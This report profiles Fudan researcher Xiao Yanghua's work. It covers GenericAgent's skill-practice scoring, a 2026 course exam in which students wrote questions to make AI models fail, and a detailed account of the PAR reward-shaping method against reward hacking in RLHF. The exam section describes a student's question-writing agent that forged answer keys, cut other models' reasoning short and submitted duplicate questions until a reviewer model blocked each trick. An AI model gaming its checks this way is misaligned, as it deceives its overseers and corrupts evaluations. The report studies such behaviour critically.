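When idle, GenericAgent can choose new skills to practise. It scores each candidate from 1 to 10 on breadth (B), depth (D), usefulness (U) and novelty (I):

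score = 0.3B + 0.2D + 0.3U + 0.2I

Breadth favours neglected categories of skill, and depth favours skills the agent already uses often. A candidate with scores of 8, 3, 7 and 5 gets 2.4 + 0.6 + 2.1 + 1.0 = 6.1. If a skill scores above 8 but the agent uses it fewer than three times in 30 days, the program lowers the weight of whichever factor contributed most. The team has too little long-term data to know whether these adjustments help.

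An agent with this much access to a computer also raises safety questions. GenericAgent keeps the files from its self-directed practice in a temporary folder, and it asks for human help after repeated failures. But the paper argues that tight limits during exploration would produce a system that is "safe, but useless". It also notes that the code-running tool could in theory do everything the other eight tools can, so restricting only those eight would offer little protection. Safety was not among the five areas the team evaluated.

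### The 2026 exam

In spring 2026 Xiao had students use GenericAgent for projects in his data-mining course. In place of the final exam, he had each of the 51 students write ten calculation questions meant to make three AI models answer incorrectly, as Shangguan News (上观新闻, 2026) reported in *4名大学生让AI考0分，复旦肖仰华：学生能力差距正被AI拉大*. Every question had to draw on the course material and have a single correct answer that the student could work out. The students had nearly a month and could use any tools, according to Zhuoyu Chen (2026) in *复旦大学这场“人考AI”的竞赛，谁赢了？*.

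Ten valid questions earned 60 points. Each wrong answer then added 1.5 points if it came from DeepSeek V4-Flash, 2 from MiniMax M2.7 or 3 from Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to a total of 100. Suppose a student's questions defeated DeepSeek six times, MiniMax five times and Claude three times. The score would be:

60 + (6 × 1.5) + (5 × 2) + (3 × 3) = 88

This is the median score, and the mean was 85.7. Fifty students caused at least one error and four drove a model to zero, but none did so with Claude.

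Some students exploited the models' limits in calculation. Handong Wu gave the models almost as much data as they could accept, knowing that one missed value would make the answer wrong. Others tested whether models would recognize flawed questions. Jiachen Wen, an economics student, wrote ten multiple-choice questions that each lacked a necessary assumption, so the right answer was always "none of the above".

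The student Jinshu Xie, who scored 97, built a system in which GPT-5.5 Pro wrote the questions and the three exam models answered them. At first, the question-writing agent cheated, a problem known as reward hacking, for which Xiao and his co-authors had proposed a remedy in 2025. It forged answer keys so that correct answers would count as wrong, limited the other models' output to cut their reasoning short, and turned down the setting that controls how much they reason. When one question succeeded, it submitted ten copies. Xie added a reviewing model, wrote rules for it to block each trick, and ran the system for four days until it produced ten acceptable questions.

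Shangguan News reported that the three models got almost all of Xie's questions wrong, but this doesn't fit his total score of 97, which included 37 of a possible 65 bonus points. Under the published rules, that means at most 20 of the 30 answers were wrong.

Xiao concluded that exams should test judgement, because AI can do the standard calculations. He said the strongest students could solve their own questions from start to finish and knew where the models were weak, while the weakest often changed a few numbers in a textbook exercise and didn't know the answer. He believes AI is widening this gap, since weaker students who let it do their homework lose practice in judging its answers. His teaching assistant, Zhonghua Hong, who also helped evaluate GenericAgent, found that some students pasted the assignment into an AI model and submitted whatever came back, while others revised their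 instructions repeatedly.

The exam shows that students differed, but it can't show that AI widened the gap without a comparison with earlier classes or with similar students who didn't use AI. The scores also reflect several abilities. Xie's success depended on skill in supervising an AI system as well as knowledge of data mining, and access to a strong model such as GPT-5.5 Pro may have helped.

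The exam models were also not the strongest of mid-2026, although Shangguan News described them as the most advanced. Anthropic already offered the larger Claude Opus 4.6, which Xiao's team had used in its GenericAgent experiments. The exam models also appear to have worked without tools, since Wu remarked that a question-answering AI couldn't use them for exact calculation. This matters most for the long calculations that Xiao singled out in high-scoring papers, such as answers correct to four decimal places. Many of these would be much easier for a model that could run code, as GenericAgent can. Wen's questions are better evidence about judgement, because a calculator doesn't supply a missing assumption.

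These limits also weaken Hao Bai's (2026) claim in *“考倒AI”是教与学的范式创新* that the exam showed AI still can't reach the level of human thought. Xiao called the errors faults that developers can locate and fix, and said the questions could serve as "hard examples", training material chosen because models fail on it. Yuxuan Zheng, an algorithm specialist at a media technology company, told Zhuoyu Chen that the idea was worth trying but that students' questions couldn't yet replace systematic testing or large professional datasets.

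Xiao plans to continue the exam in a more systematic form. He has also increased the number of practical exercises in the course from one or two a term to nine in spring 2026. Students now ask an AI model about unfamiliar concepts before class and spend more of the lesson discussing how to tell whether a result is right.

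## What did he and his co-authors propose against reward hacking?

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, without doing the task better, as the agent that forged answer keys for Xiao's 2026 exam did. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a partial remedy for language models that learn from human preferences. The method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compresses very high scores so that a model gains little by raising them further.

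The paper doesn't describe Xiao's part in the work, and states only that the first two authors, Jiayi Fu and Xuandong Zhao, contributed equally. The current version lists Fu at INSAIT, an institute of Sofia University, and Zhao at the University of California, Berkeley. Chengyuan Yao, Heng Wang and Qi Han are at StepFun, the company where Xintao Wang led the role-playing research. Xiao is the only author listed at Fudan. He was the last of the original six authors, but Yuxia Wang of INSAIT joined later and is now listed after him.

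### How a score can part from quality

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards answers that people prefer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) divides the usual procedure into three stages:

1. Developers train the model on good example answers. A fixed copy of the result later serves as the reference model.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score.
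3. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to raise its scores.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If two answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that people prefer A is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives a simpler form:

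P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If the preferred answer scores 1 and the other scores 0, that choice has a predicted probability of 0.73. Scores of 101 and 100 would give the same probability, so a single score means little without another to compare it with.

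For the third stage, many developers use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains another network, the critic, alongside the language model. As the model writes an answer, the critic predicts the reward. PPO then makes the model's word choices more likely if the actual reward is higher than predicted, and less likely if it is lower. PPO also limits the size of each adjustment, and a separate penalty helps keep the model close to the reference model.

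The reward model is the weak point because it learns any pattern that tends to go with the preferred answers. If people often choose the longer answer, it may reward length itself. *AutoRule* (2025) cites a study by Singhal and colleagues in which training for length alone worked about as well as using a learned reward model. Higher scores may go with better answers at first and with worse ones later. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Khalaf and colleagues of this rise and fall in quality for systems that apply the scores while a model is answering rather than in training.

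Fu and colleagues give two examples from models they trained on raw scores. A user wanted slides about chip design in aerospace and defence, and the model mixed technical words with phrases such as "captivating cosmic threads". Another user wanted to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. The model described Caribbean beaches and resorts at length but never made the comparison.

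### The two principles and PAR

The current version of the paper proposes two design principles. The first is that the reward should be bounded, or kept within fixed limits. Very large rewards make the critic hard to train because its training uses squared errors. If the critic predicts 2, a reward of 3 gives a squared error of 1, while a reward of 12 gives 100. A few extreme scores can dominate the critic's training, and its bad predictions then cause overly large changes to the language model.

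The second principle is that the reward should grow fast at first and then level off. Fu and colleagues found that a model can learn quickly from low scores with little risk, while high scores are more open to hacking. An early version of the paper had a third principle, that the reward should depend on how far an answer's score is above or below a reference answer's. The current version keeps this step but no longer lists it as a principle.

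To apply PAR, the reference model first answers the same prompt. The program subtracts the reference answer's score, r_ref, from the new answer's score, r, and applies the sigmoid:

PAR reward = σ(r − r_ref)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the new answer as A and the reference answer as B. The reward is therefore the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. If there are several reference answers, the program averages the probabilities.

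| Score above the reference | PAR reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 |

Under PAR, raising the score from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02. With raw scores, the second increase would add twice as much as the first. Under PAR it adds so little that the penalty for drifting from the reference model can easily outweigh it.

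The subtraction matters because it starts training on the steep part of the sigmoid. The model begins as a copy of the reference model, so the difference between their scores is usually near 0. If both models' answers score 5, improving the trained model's answer to 6 raises the reward by 0.23. Without the subtraction, the same improvement would raise it by only 0.004, because the sigmoid is almost flat between 5 and 6.

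Both parts of PAR had appeared in earlier work. Shen and colleagues subtracted reference scores in 2024 but did not apply a sigmoid. That same year, Zihao Wang and colleagues used the logarithm of the sigmoid, which has an upper limit but no lower one. An answer 8 points below the reference gets about −8 from Wang's formula and about 0.0003 from PAR. Because PAR is a small change to these methods, the case for it depends mainly on whether it works better.

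### The theoretical argument

Fu and colleagues prove two theorems about noise in training. The first concerns the return G, the total reward after later rewards have been scaled down by a discount factor γ. If every reward is between −1 and 1, then:

Var(G) ≤ 1/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, the variance can be at most 100. However, Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training of language models uses γ = 1, for which the formula gives no finite limit. A simpler argument still supports the first principle, because PAR's reward lies between 0 and 1 and so can't have a variance above 1/4. Its own contribution to the noise therefore stays small whatever the value of γ.

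According to the second theorem, if the average reward for an answer must equal σ(r − r_ref), then giving exactly that reward every time makes the updates least noisy. For instance, a steady reward of 0.88 is less noisy than a reward of 1 given 88% of the time and 0 otherwise. This is a good reason to avoid adding randomness, but it doesn't show that the sigmoid is the best curve. In the early version's tests, several similar curves performed about as well, as long as they also used the difference from a reference score.

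### What the experiments found

The first experiments used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on roughly 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback dataset. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, before reinforcement learning, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table shows the early version's results after one pass through the data. The win rates are from the AlpacaEval 2.0 test and are adjusted for answer length. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10, and the starting model scored 4.56.

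| Method | What it does | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | Uses the raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| PAR | Applies the sigmoid to the difference from a reference | 70.8% | 5.06 |
| Minmax | Rescales scores by the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| WARM | Averages the weights of several reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| LSC | Uses the logarithm of the sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
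| ODIN, Reg, Meanstd and Clip | Change the reward model, or standardize or cap the score | Almost 0% | 1.26–1.51 |

PAR did best, but by less than once claimed. The abstract of *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* on the ICML 2025 site gives it a lead of at least 5 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0. In the early version's results, PAR led Minmax by 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the adjustment for length. The current abstract no longer includes the claim.

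The near-zero win rate without shaping was measured at the end of training. At its best point during the same run, the unshaped model reached 70.5%, almost exactly what PAR had at the end. The early version acknowledged that PAR doesn't improve peak performance. With PAR, however, developers don't have to stop training at just the right moment, which is hard to find without an outside measure of quality such as DeepSeek-V3's judgements.

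When the team trained for a second pass, the win rates of Minmax and WARM fell while PAR's stayed high and fairly stable. The team still expects reward hacking if training goes on long enough. PAR also needs only one reference answer per prompt, which worked about as well as ten and much better than none.

Other tests support the two principles. Capping the raw score, or strengthening the penalty for drift, lowered the scores but raised the win rate. With a curve that grew slowly at first, the model learned less early on and hacked the reward later. The team also found that the reward model's estimates matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements less closely above a probability of about 0.8, which corresponds to a score only ln 4 ≈ 1.4 points above the reference. PAR still offers up to 0.2 of extra reward beyond that point, so it reduces the incentive to enter the unreliable range but doesn't remove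 it.

A second set of experiments used another dataset, HH-RLHF, with four base models and four training algorithms. PAR helped most with algorithms that have a critic. With A2C, one of these algorithms, Gemma2-2B's win rate fell to 40% without reward shaping, while PAR kept it near 74%. The larger Gemma2-9B's win rate fell from about 50% to zero without shaping. PAR prevented this but improved the win rate only modestly.

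The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic and instead compares several answers to the same prompt. Llama3.1-8B ended at about 62% with PAR and 52% without it, so PAR slowed the decline but didn't stop it. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the result was slightly worse with PAR (81%) than without it (84%). PAR also made little difference to this model under PPO. The authors suggest that the model's earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive to shaping, but they didn't test this.

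These mixed results don't support the paper's claim that PAR consistently beats unshaped rewards under PPO and A2C. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler alternative, reached about 74% with Llama3.1-8B, well above PAR's result with GRPO. DPO learns from people's choices without a separate reward model, so it has no score for PAR to reshape.

### What a bounded reward leaves unsolved

PAR changes the gap between two answers' rewards but never which answer scores higher. Suppose a useful price comparison scores 1 point above the reference and a long description of beaches scores 3. PAR turns these into rewards of 0.73 and 0.95. The gap shrinks from 2 to 0.22, but training still favours the wrong answer. The early version noted that most shaping methods have no effect on an online form of DPO, because they preserve the order of the scores and this form uses the reward model only to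 pick the better of two answers.

Because PAR compresses high rewards, it may give an excellent answer almost the same reward as a very good one, even when the reward model has scored both accurately. It suits a reward model whose high scores are unreliable, but it could hold back learning from one whose high scores are accurate.

Correcting wrong preferences requires work on the reward model itself. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) traces part of the problem to patterns unrelated to quality that reward models inherit from the language models they are built on. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also tries to make the reward model depend less on misleading patterns. Fu and colleagues present PAR as compatible with such defences because it acts only after the reward model has produced a score.

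*One Bias After Another*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. It also found biases towards the styles of particular models and towards answers in certain positions. The paper proposes "mechanistic reward shaping", which targets specific biases with simple causes, whereas PAR treats every high score alike.

Direct comparisons with PAR are harder to find. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appears to cite the PAR paper in passing, but its main results don't include PAR. It uses "reward shaping" in a different sense, to mean dividing the reward for a whole answer among its individual words so that the model gets feedback on which ones helped.

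PAR is of little use when a program can check the answer, as in much training on mathematics and code. The reward there is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it is already bounded. Applying PAR would shrink the gap between the two rewards from 1 to 0.23. With GRPO, even that would make practically no difference, because the algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of answers.

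Models can still hack checkable rewards, for example by reaching the right answer through invalid reasoning. Bounding the reward doesn't help with that, and it wouldn't have stopped the exam agent, because a forged success already counted as a full success. Such cases need a better check, like the reviewing model that Jinshu Xie added.

### Public statements on AI risk

Xiao has also spoken publicly about AI risk, though more about its effects on society than about training methods. At the 2024 Inclusion·Bund conference, he discussed AI and brain–computer interfaces with Han Bicheng, head of Zhejiang Qiangnao Technology. According to AntTech's *Human‑Machine Symbiosis and AI Ethics*, they covered changes to human identity and social relations, and stressed human-centred guidelines and early governance to prevent misuse. The summary attributes these views to both men jointly, so it is weak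 evidence of Xiao's own position.

His endorsement of a book by Yang Qingfeng, a Fudan philosopher of technology, is more direct but very general. Xiao recommends the book's account of risks and countermeasures to everyone concerned with "intelligent technology and the future of humanity". The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which published the endorsement, describes him as an AI scientist at the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science and director of the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Data Science. AntTech also lists him as the laboratory's director, so Baidu Baike is not the only source for that post.
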